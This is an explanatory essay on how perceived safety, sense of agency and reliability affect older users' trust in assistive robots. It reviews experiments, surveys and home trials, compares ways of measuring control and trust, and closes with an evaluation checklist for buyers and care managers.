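Many people who design assistive robots believe that users trust a robot when they feel safe with it and feel in control of it. As a causal chain, the claim has three links:

1. The robot's design and behaviour change how safe the user feels and how strong her sense of agency is.
2. These feelings raise or lower her trust.
3. Her trust determines how far she relies on the robot.

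Experiments support the idea that a robot's design affects how people feel about it. A robot dog seemed safer when it crawled than when it trotted, and people felt less in control of a robotic arm as the software took over more of the steering. The link from trust to reliance looks weaker, since Salem's participants obeyed a robot they trusted less.

The most important part of the claim is the middle link, that feeling safe or in control affects trust. A good test would change how safe or in control people feel while keeping the robot's reliability the same, then measure whether trust changes. Reliability must stay the same because a clumsy robot both frightens people and loses their trust, so fear and distrust would occur together even if neither caused the other.

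### What experiments show

Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, came close to such a test. They invited 33 people aged 19 to 40 to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where a humanoid robot called Pepper asked them to help feed an absent friend's cat. The researchers told 16 of them that the robot was acting by itself, and told the other 17 that a person was controlling it and showed them the control room. In fact an operator controlled it for both groups, so its behaviour was the same.

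Participants who believed that the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere than those who knew about an operator did, at 6.4 against 5.2 on a scale that ends at 7. The two groups' ratings of how capable, reliable and ethical it was did not differ significantly. The difference in sincerity is shaky because its p-value of 0.038 would not survive the usual correction for comparing four aspects of trust, and because the group that knew about an operator also happened to be more conscientious.

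The two groups did not behave differently either. Overall, 25 people showed the robot their identity document when it asked, and 24 filled the cat's bowl. When a participant held up a clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution", the robot approved it for the cat. Only 15 people joined the robot in a dance. People seem to have found it easier to refuse something embarrassing than something risky, perhaps because they were really embarrassed but treated the risk as part of a game.

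In this experiment, believing that a robot acts alone had almost no effect on trust. Neither story gave participants any control, so we can learn little from it about the sense of agency. Participants in the experiment with the robotic arm did lose some control, but the researchers measured their sense of agency and the arm's path, not their trust. It is plausible that giving users more control makes them trust a robot more, but these experiments don't show that it does.

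### What correlations show

There is more evidence on perceived safety, most of it correlational. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* reports a strong negative relationship between trust and perceived relational risk, which is roughly how risky people think it is to rely on a particular system. Some of this relationship comes from the definitions. If trust is a willingness to accept a risk, someone who considers the risk large will almost inevitably report less trust.

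The most relevant survey is in Zafrani's doctoral thesis, *Between Fear and Trust* (2022). In this online survey, 384 older adults assessed Gymmy, a robot that demonstrates exercises and sets memory and arithmetic games. Zafrani measured their trust and technophobia (fear of technology, in this case robots) together because earlier studies had examined them separately. Technophobia was considerably more strongly related than trust to how participants expected to experience the robot.

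Zafrani's result suggests that fear worsens people's opinion of the robot directly, as well as by lowering their trust. If fear worked only through trust, it should add little to a prediction of their opinion once their trust is known. A frightened person might believe that Gymmy is reliable and still not want it in the living room. However, technophobia is a general attitude, while perceived safety concerns one robot, and the survey's outcome measure was people's opinion of Gymmy.

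Fallahi and colleagues found something similar in a small study. People who disliked the idea of robots influencing society felt more discomfort with Pepper (a correlation of 0.50) and found it less warm (−0.44). But neither attitudes nor personality correlated significantly with any aspect of trust, so the paper's conclusion that attitudes predict trust better than perceived autonomy does goes beyond its data.

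Causation could also run in the opposite direction. *What Makes People Trust Robots?* (Nandi, 2026) describes a survey of 201 people in China about cooking robots. The researchers' model assumes that trust makes a robot seem less risky, and that people who see less risk are more willing to adopt it. The American survey of four household robots likewise assumed that trust in an operator raises the sense of agency. Surveys like these cannot show which model is right, because the researchers choose the direction of each causal link before they fit the model to the data.

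### What interviews and a home trial show

Zafrani also lent Gymmy to 19 older adults, who used it at home for about six weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Zafrani combined interviews, weekly surveys and the robot's records of use. The participants fell into two groups: "Fans", who enjoyed Gymmy, trusted it and made it part of their lives, and "Skeptics", who disliked it and found the experience disappointing. Only the Skeptics had expressed fear of such technology before the trial.

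The fear came first, so it could not have been a reaction to Gymmy's faults, a possibility that a single survey could not rule out. But people who fear robots may also differ in other ways, such as in their experience with computers, and 19 volunteers are too few to separate these influences. The trial is a good reason to ask people about their fears before installing a robot.

There is less evidence about control here. Two of the younger people Wald and colleagues interviewed would not buy the feeding robot because they were uncomfortable with robots having full or "too much" autonomy. Their remarks do not show whether more control would have changed their minds.

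The people for whom control matters most are largely missing from this research. Gul and colleagues found that most studies of older adults' trust in socially assistive robots took place in laboratories, relied on self-reports, and often involved healthy people without age-related disabilities. Someone who cannot push a robot away may need to feel in control before she trusts it. So feeling safe and trusting a robot are probably linked, though the direction of the link is uncertain, and a link between agency and trust is a reasonable guess.

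### Reliability as a rival explanation

Trust might instead depend on performance, with people feeling safe and in control because the robot works. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 17 people, all but two of them over 60. They sat opposite a small humanoid robot called NAO, which told them which of two coloured supplements to take, though they did not actually swallow any.

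NAO was warm with some participants, offering a handshake, asking how they were and responding to their facial expressions. With others it was polite but distant. It mistakenly told ten of the 17 participants to take the red pill as their daytime supplement, when the label in front of them showed that red was for the night. It then corrected itself and apologised. The warm version put a hand to its chest, bowed and said it was truly sorry.

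| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | No mistake | Wrong pill, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Warm robot | 4.11 (3 people) | 3.12 (4 people) |
| Cold robot | 3.33 (4 people) | 3.11 (6 people) |

Among people who saw the mistake, warmth made no difference. Masala and Giorgi, who both worked on the pilot, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) that reliability is the primary driver of trust in sensitive tasks and that the error "significantly reduced" trust. The original paper gives only averages and no significance test. The overall gap between the error and no-error groups was 0.55 points, and its standard error works out at about 0.47, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Each person met only one version of NAO, so the pilot compares small groups and does not show that any individual's trust fell.

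Wald and colleagues did measure the same people before and after mistakes, and their results fit the reliability explanation less well. A robot held out spoonfuls of food to ten people at a university (median age 26) and nine residents of an independent living facility (median age 83). After three correct attempts, the robot made three planned mistakes over the next six attempts. It might come up with an empty spoon, tip food onto the person, or catch the bowl and fling food at them.

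The younger participants' trust fell and stayed down, while the older participants' trust did not change significantly. When participants were asked what they thought of using or buying such a robot, 83% of the older group's statements were about other things, such as whether it would replace human company, compared with 52% of the younger group's.

This does not prove that older people forgive robots more easily. The two groups' changes in trust did not differ significantly, and when asked whether the robot had performed as expected, only four of the nine older participants mentioned a mistake, compared with eight of the nine younger ones. Some older participants may not have counted an empty spoon as a fault, and none had any experience with robots to compare it with.

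People may judge a robot on its reliability mainly when a mistake could hurt them. A wrong pill is more serious than spilled pudding, so reliability is more likely to shape trust in a robot that handles medicine than in one that helps with meals. Whatever affects trust in practice, it should follow reliability, and the results at the living facility suggest that some users will not adjust their trust without help.

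### Trust in whoever provides the robot

Another rival explanation is that people trust or distrust the organisation behind the robot. *The Social Triad Model* bases this explanation on three attempts to run the same experiment with the same industrial robot arm, which helped people pull bolts out of tubes.

Researchers planned studies with the same robot and task at three sites. At a university, volunteers raised few concerns. At a factory without a union, workers feared that managers would use their scores to decide whom to dismiss. The study went ahead after the researchers held design workshops with the staff and agreed that the company would never see any individual's results. At the third site, the company was already in a dispute with a union about automation. The workers saw the study as management's project, and it never started.

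This comparison of three workplaces was not a controlled experiment, and it shows who was willing to take part rather than how much anyone trusted the arm. But the workers at the third site never got to try the robot, so neither its reliability nor its manner could have explained their refusal.

The paper also describes a workshop in which 11 people aged 18 to 30 built Lego models of care robots. They liked the idea of a robot that would keep secrets better than a colleague. When the researchers asked them to reverse their stories, one participant realised that a manager might exploit what the robot had learned. Users who confide in a robot therefore also have to trust everyone who can read its memory.

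The provider's trustworthiness and the robot's reliability probably matter for different decisions. The woman can count missed reminders, so her trust in them can follow the robot's record. She cannot tell how often someone at the leasing company looks at her data or what an update will change, so there she has to judge the company by its contract, its connection logs, how it reports faults and how easily she can leave. Trust in remote operators raises the same problem. Evidence that the company protects her privacy is not evidence that its robot can pick the right pill, or vice versa.

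Fear and the provider's reputation seem most likely to decide whether a user accepts the robot at first, and the robot's mistakes seem most likely to decide how long she keeps relying on it. The evidence for this order is suggestive at best. A direct test would give several groups the same robot, with the same error rate, and tell each group that a different organisation supplied it.

### Stating limits and admitting mistakes

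The company should state the robot's limits for each job before the user first relies on it. A figure such as "98% reliable" is not enough. For reminders, she needs to know that the robot misses about two in a hundred, that it cannot tell whether she swallowed the pill, and whom to call if it goes silent. For fetching, she needs to know which objects it often drops. Early mistakes damage trust the most, so warning her to expect some may also keep her from giving up on the robot after a miss in the first week. She could keep her old paper chart for the first month and start the robot on jobs where mistakes do little harm.

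How a robot admits a mistake affects what people think of it. Giorgi and colleagues summarise an experiment, Cameron's *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, in which a robot made an error. People saw the robot as more capable if it acknowledged the mistake and said it intended to fix it. If it simply apologised, they liked it more and were more willing to use it.

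An apology may make people want to keep a robot that has not improved, and a promise to do better may make it seem more capable than it is. The robot should promise only corrections it can make. If it missed an eight o'clock medication reminder, for example, it can say so at half past ten, add that the tablet is still in the dispenser, and suggest asking the pharmacist whether to take it late. It should also tell the user to rely on their paper chart until the company has found the fault. The robot can admit only the mistakes it detects, so the user also needs an easy way to report others.

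Trust can recover without any improvement in the robot. In the same study by Wald and colleagues, the younger group also let a robot wipe shaving cream off their legs with a washcloth. Their trust fell when it began to make mistakes, then returned almost to its starting level while the mistakes continued. They may have decided that the mistakes were harmless, which would be reasonable for shaving cream, or they may have got used to them, and that would be dangerous if the robot were handling medicine.

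Rebuilding trust should therefore depend on evidence. If the company fixes the reminder fault, the woman would need about 150 reminders in a row without a miss (3/150 = 0.02), or 75 days at two a day, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is now below 2%. Until then, she should keep checking the dispenser for the heart tablet, even if the apology was sincere.

### Warmth the robot has not earned

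When NAO made no mistake, the warm version scored 4.11 for trust and the cold one 3.33, although both had given the same correct instruction. The groups of three and four people were too small to establish that the difference is real. If it is, a handshake and a few kind words earned the robot more trust than its performance justified. Giorgi and colleagues treat this as an advantage of warmth, but it would also help a company sell a bad robot. One 77-year-old participant told them, "You've got to trust the robot, it's just like (a) human being".

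Confident wording may have a similar effect. *I am robot, your health adviser for older adults* (2025) examined older people's trust in a robot's advice on mild remedies and their willingness to follow it. According to Masala and Giorgi's summary, participants who had heard the robot only describe supplements trusted it less when it moved on to medicines, while those who had heard it recommend supplements continued to trust it. Masala and Giorgi suggest that recommending makes a robot seem more expert. But the robot had the same knowledge of medicines in both cases, and the participants who became more cautious may have judged better.

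Human likeness can also make people less watchful. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) had people sort and assemble parts with a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, which acted as their subordinate, equal or supervisor. People took more responsibility for the task when working with the machine-like robot, especially when it was their subordinate. This favors a machine-like assistive robot when the user is supposed to be in charge, at least for jobs she needs to check.

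There is still a good case for warmth. If fear keeps people from using robots that would help them, a friendly manner could get them to try one and judge it by its work. Some older people also value warmth for its own sake. An 80-year-old woman who met the cold NAO found it efficient but missed the empathy and solidarity that she thought older people need. But warmth does not work on everyone. Only three of the seven people to whom NAO offered its hand shook it, and one of them complained about its hard, cold fingers.

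A designer can keep a robot warm while limiting how much trust the warmth earns. The robot can be cheerful when it suggests a walk and plain when it asks the user to confirm a medicine. The company can also compare a warm version with a plain one that makes as many mistakes. If users of the warm version check the dispenser less often, the friendliness is causing them to miss doses, and the company should tone it down for that job even if users like the warm robot better.

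## Testing whether the user is really in control

A company can count how often a user checks the pill dispenser, so checking is a useful measure of trust. Her sense of agency, her feeling of safety and her actual control need other measures, because one can be high while another is low. For example, she may feel entirely in charge of a robot even though her daughter changes its settings remotely every week.

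### Asking people whether they feel in control

A questionnaire is the simplest way to measure the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) has 13 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), such as "I am in full control of what I do" and, for the opposite feeling, "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". It gives separate scores for positive and negative sense of agency. When 91 people filled it in again after two months, the two scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 and 0.74.

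That stability makes the scale less useful for comparing robots. It measures a person's general belief that she is the author of her actions, which would probably change little if she switched robots. Robot researchers therefore write their own statements about the robot, as Yang and colleagues did for the six ratings in *Preserving Sense of Agency*.

Another option is the Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which comes from hypnosis research and has ten statements about an experience that has just ended. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual reality study, includes a version for general use. Some statements measure whether people felt that their actions were involuntary, and others whether the actions felt effortless. An evaluator of assistive robots should keep the two scores separate, since users generally want a robot to save them effort without taking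 over their choices.

Questionnaires are inexpensive and can be used after almost any task. But people's answers may be influenced by how the task turned out, or by politeness toward the researcher who brought the robot. Some people with dementia or severe speech problems cannot fill them in. A high rating also doesn't show that the robot did what the user told it to.

### Timing the gap between action and result

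Researchers can also measure how people perceive time, as Didion and colleagues did. They look for intentional binding, in which an action and its result seem closer together in time than they were, and take it as a sign that the person feels she caused the result.

In the most common method, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and press a button that sounds a beep a quarter of a second later. They report where the hand was when they pressed the button or when they heard the beep. The researchers compare these reports with trials that had only a press or only a beep. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) found that people placed a button press about 18 milliseconds too late and the beep about 37 milliseconds too early. Added together before rounding, these shifts give a binding of about 54 milliseconds. The binding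 was 96 milliseconds when people tapped their own forearm and 41 when they tapped a touchpad.

If this measure reflects what people experience, the forearm should also make them feel most in control. Bergström and colleagues tested this by having 42 people play a simple shooting game with each of the three devices and rate how much control they felt. The forearm beat the touchpad on all three questions about control, but the button tied with the forearm on two of them and beat it on the third. Players hit 96% of targets with the button and 92% with the forearm, and the researchers suspect that hitting more targets raised their ratings.

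Bergström and colleagues conclude that neither timing nor questionnaires are enough on their own. They collected the timings and the ratings in separate experiments, so they could not check whether the people with the strongest binding also felt most in control. Their result still matters for robot testing, because users may report more control over a new version that drops fewer cups even though their controls are the same.

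Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Intentional Binding*. Many earlier experiments compared people who acted with people who only watched, so the groups differed in movement as well as in control. Gutzeit and colleagues had participants press a key in both conditions. In one, the press made a symbol change colour. In the other, the symbol was already changing colour at random, so the last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible only in the first condition, but their time estimates were the same in both.

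Self-reports and time estimates also gave different results in the experiments by Didion and colleagues. Giving a specific instruction made people more likely to say they had caused the outcome, but had no significant effect on their time estimates. A designer who relied only on time estimates might conclude that giving users a specific choice is pointless.

The clock method also has practical problems. Sessions took about 80 minutes for three devices, and the method works only for a single quick action with an immediate result. It could not be used on a robot that takes two minutes to fetch a glass, so questionnaires and a record of what the robot did are the better choice at home.

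### Scales for safety and trust

Researchers often measure perceived safety with part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a short scale of how calm people feel. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 12-item alternative that also covers how physically vulnerable people feel, how ominous the robot seems and how ready they are to deal with it. The new scale predicted the study's data better than the Godspeed scale did, and ratings changed with the robot's speed. The vulnerability items are especially relevant to users who cannot move out of the way.

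A single overall rating can hide a moment when the user was frightened. Participants in *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a study of a medical evacuation robot, rated how safe they felt during five separate parts of each encounter. An evaluator could do the same when a robot brings a drink to someone in bed, asking the user to rate the approach, the arm's movement across the bed and the handover separately. Neither overall nor separate ratings measure how dangerous the robot is, which requires engineering tests and accident records.

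Scales with "trust" in their names measure different things. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI includes questions such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. A scale for industrial robots includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy", which is closer to a measure of perceived safety. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used both scales and interpreted the answers alongside people's behaviour.

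The percentage question can help check whether trust is calibrated. If a user thinks the robot gives 99% of her reminders and an independent record shows 94%, she trusts it too much for that job. Evaluators should ask about each job separately and repeat the question over time. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a 14-item version at five points in time. A user's answer is an opinion, though, and she may rely on the robot more or less than that opinion justifies.

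The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust measures reliability, competence, ethics, transparency and benevolence separately, which matters because one can rise while another falls. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), when a robot serving ice cream teased people with false handovers, they found it more competent but trusted it less.

Few studies measure trust the same way. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a literature review, reports that 26.5% of studies used questions written for that study, 20.6% used validated scales, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. A company that advertises "high trust" should show the questions it asked.

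### Counting what the robot obeys

Actual control is easier to define than the feeling of control. An evaluator can count how many of the user's orders the robot carried out, how many of her attempts to overrule or stop it succeeded, and how many of the changes to its settings she made. These invented figures are for the 79-year-old woman's first month with the leased robot.

| Count | Result | What it could hide |
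|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out | 171 of 190 (90%) | Requests she has given up making |
| Overrides achieved | 6 of 8 (75%) | Shouts of "stop" that the microphone missed |
| Settings changed by her | 1 of 9 (11%) | Changes her daughter made because she asked for them |

The 19 failed orders may only have meant some extra walking for her. The two failed overrides are more worrying, and the company should find out what the robot was doing each time and how long it carried on. It should also ask why someone else made eight of the nine changes.

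If a user rarely overrides the robot, it may be doing what she wants, or she may not know how to stop it. Asking her to stop it during a harmless job would show whether she knows how. The robot's log cannot include commands it failed to detect, so someone also has to watch her use it for a few hours, or she can note each failure on paper.

Counts, such as how many overrides succeed, are most informative alongside users' ratings of how much control they have. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) pairs logs of users' inputs and the robot's responses with ratings of statements such as "The robot respected my autonomy". If a user feels in control but most of her overrides fail, the controls need repair. If her overrides work and she still feels powerless, she may need practice, or the robot may be interrupting her too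 often.

### Mostly short laboratory tasks

*Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured autonomy or sense of agency in people interacting with robots. The review selected them from 728 records found in five databases. They were published between 2011 and early 2024, ten of them in 2023.

Five studies used intentional binding, and one of these also used a questionnaire. Most of the others relied on rating scales, but only two used the same scale, and four used single questions. Three studies used interviews without explaining how the researchers decided which remarks were about autonomy or agency. Glawe and colleagues judged the results too varied to combine statistically, and found no type of robot behaviour that consistently raised or lowered people's autonomy or sense of agency.

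Evaluations in the field have been described as "predominantly short, lab-based, and task-focused". Such tests can still be useful. In an experiment with delivery robots, pedestrians felt more agency when the robot displayed its own planned path, and less when it displayed the path it expected them to take. But a short test cannot show whether a user has more control over her life after a year with a robot.

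Researchers have also studied autonomy and agency separately. Those who study autonomy ask whether people feel they act by their own values, while most who study agency look at the feeling of control over an action. Glawe and colleagues found no study that combined the two, so nobody has established that a user who feels in control of her robot also feels in control of her life.

The review covers only part of the evidence on assistive robots. Six of its 22 studies concerned health or care, and Glawe and colleagues left out robots that need a human operator, such as an arm steered by joystick. They also acknowledge that they missed two relevant studies and did not formally assess the quality of those they included.

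### Months at home

Home trials show what people do with a robot once the researchers have left. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of people using social robots in real homes. The trials lasted from two days to four years, but only a few went beyond three months, and most had fewer than 20 participants.

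People often lost interest as they got to know what the robot could do. But in seven studies, longer use made people more familiar with the robot, more confident or more attached to it. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues could not tell when the novelty wears off. A two-week trial may therefore end before excitement turns to boredom, or before confusion turns to confidence.

Poor performance, such as failed speech recognition or navigation, was a barrier to use in 23 of the 39 studies. Feeling in control of the robot encouraged use in six studies, and a lack of control discouraged it in two. These counts are not evidence that control matters less than performance, because researchers who never asked about control were unlikely to find that it mattered.

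Taking part in a study can change how people use a robot. Some participants felt obliged to use it, some handled it cautiously for fear of damaging it, and some used it more at the beginning and end of the trial. In seven studies, carers or researchers encouraged or told people to interact with the robot. Usage figures from such trials probably overstate how much paying customers would use the robot. Several studies also failed to report how many people declined to answer or why, and the people who felt least in control may have been among them.

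Use can decline for harmless reasons. Visitors and holidays interrupted use in some homes, and a user who has made a habit of her morning walk may no longer need the robot to suggest it. The company should repeat its counts and questions after a week, a month, three months and six months, and ask her about any large change. For example, she may have stopped correcting the robot because it has learned her preferences, or because she has given up.

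### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the leasing company has two versions of its robot, one that lets the user move and mute reminders by voice and one that requires her to use a tablet. Each participant lives with both versions for a month and rates her control over each by scoring six statements from 1 to 5. Half the participants start with voice and half with the tablet, so that practice and fading novelty do not favour either version.

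The company decides in advance that a difference of 0.5 points would matter. That is what it would get if people rated three of the six statements one point higher. It also expects the differences between each person's two scores to have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.0. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.5, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people it needs is roughly

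n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.0² / 0.5² ≈ 31

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The exact calculation gives 34 participants, because the company has to estimate the spread from the same small sample. Gutzeit and colleagues calculated about 33 for an experiment with the same proportions. If one in five participants might drop out, the company should recruit 43.

If each person tries only one version, the company needs about 64 people per group, or 128 in total, assuming the scores within each group also have a standard deviation of 1.0. This design needs more people because some people give high ratings to everything, a tendency that largely cancels out when the same person rates both versions.

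With only 20 people trying both versions, the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.5 points falls to about 56%. Suppose people in such a study rate voice control 0.3 points higher than the tablet on average. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.77, so the tablet could be slightly better or voice control much better. A company that reports "no significant difference" from this study has not shown that the versions are equally good.

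A significant result from 20 people can also mislead. With this spread, the observed difference has to be at least 0.47 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.25, only studies that overestimated it by a factor of nearly two or more would find a significant difference.

Small studies are better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 15% of users cannot press the mute button, a study with 20 participants has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance is only 18%. Even if all 20 participants manage to stop the robot, as many as 15% of similar users might be unable to. Choosing participants who resemble the eventual users matters as much as their number, since testing 34 healthy students would reveal little about people with weak hands.

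### A checklist for buyers, care managers and inspectors

A buyer can carry out the demonstrations below in an afternoon, ideally in the user's home before signing a contract. A care manager should repeat them for each resident and keep records. An inspector can choose a few residents and compare their records with what those residents can do.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Can she give it orders? | She gives ten everyday orders in her own words, including some when she is tired or there is noise. The company supplies the share of orders carried out in other homes. |
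| Can she stop it? | She stops it herself from her bed, her chair and the bathroom, with the robot at work in each case. Someone measures how long it takes to stop. |
| Can she overrule it? | A log of overrides tried and achieved, and a written list of the orders the robot will refuse. |
| Can she change its settings? | She moves one reminder and then restores the old time. The history shows who made every earlier change. |
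| Who else can control it or watch through it? | A list of everyone with access, the log of remote connections, and the contract terms on cameras and data. |
| Does it report accurately? | A comparison of its own report for one week with a separate record, such as the pill dispenser's. |
| How reliable is it at each job? | Attempts and failures for each job, the number of homes, and the software version. An average over all jobs is not enough. |
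| Is it safe for someone with her disabilities? | The certificate and the edition of the standard, the risk assessment for a person who cannot step aside, and reports of injuries and near misses. |
| Does she feel safe with it? | Her ratings for each part of a job, and notes on whether she flinches, leaves the room or asks someone to stay. |
| Does she trust it the right amount? | Her estimate of how often it succeeds at each job, next to the recorded rate. |
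| Did the company test it with people like her? | The participants' ages and disabilities, how many took part, how many dropped out and why, and the full wording of the questions. |
| Do people still use it after the first months? | Monthly use and returns from homes that have had it for at least six months, without staff prompting people to use it. |
| Will the answers stay true? | A promise to announce updates in advance, and a date for repeating these checks after each major one. |
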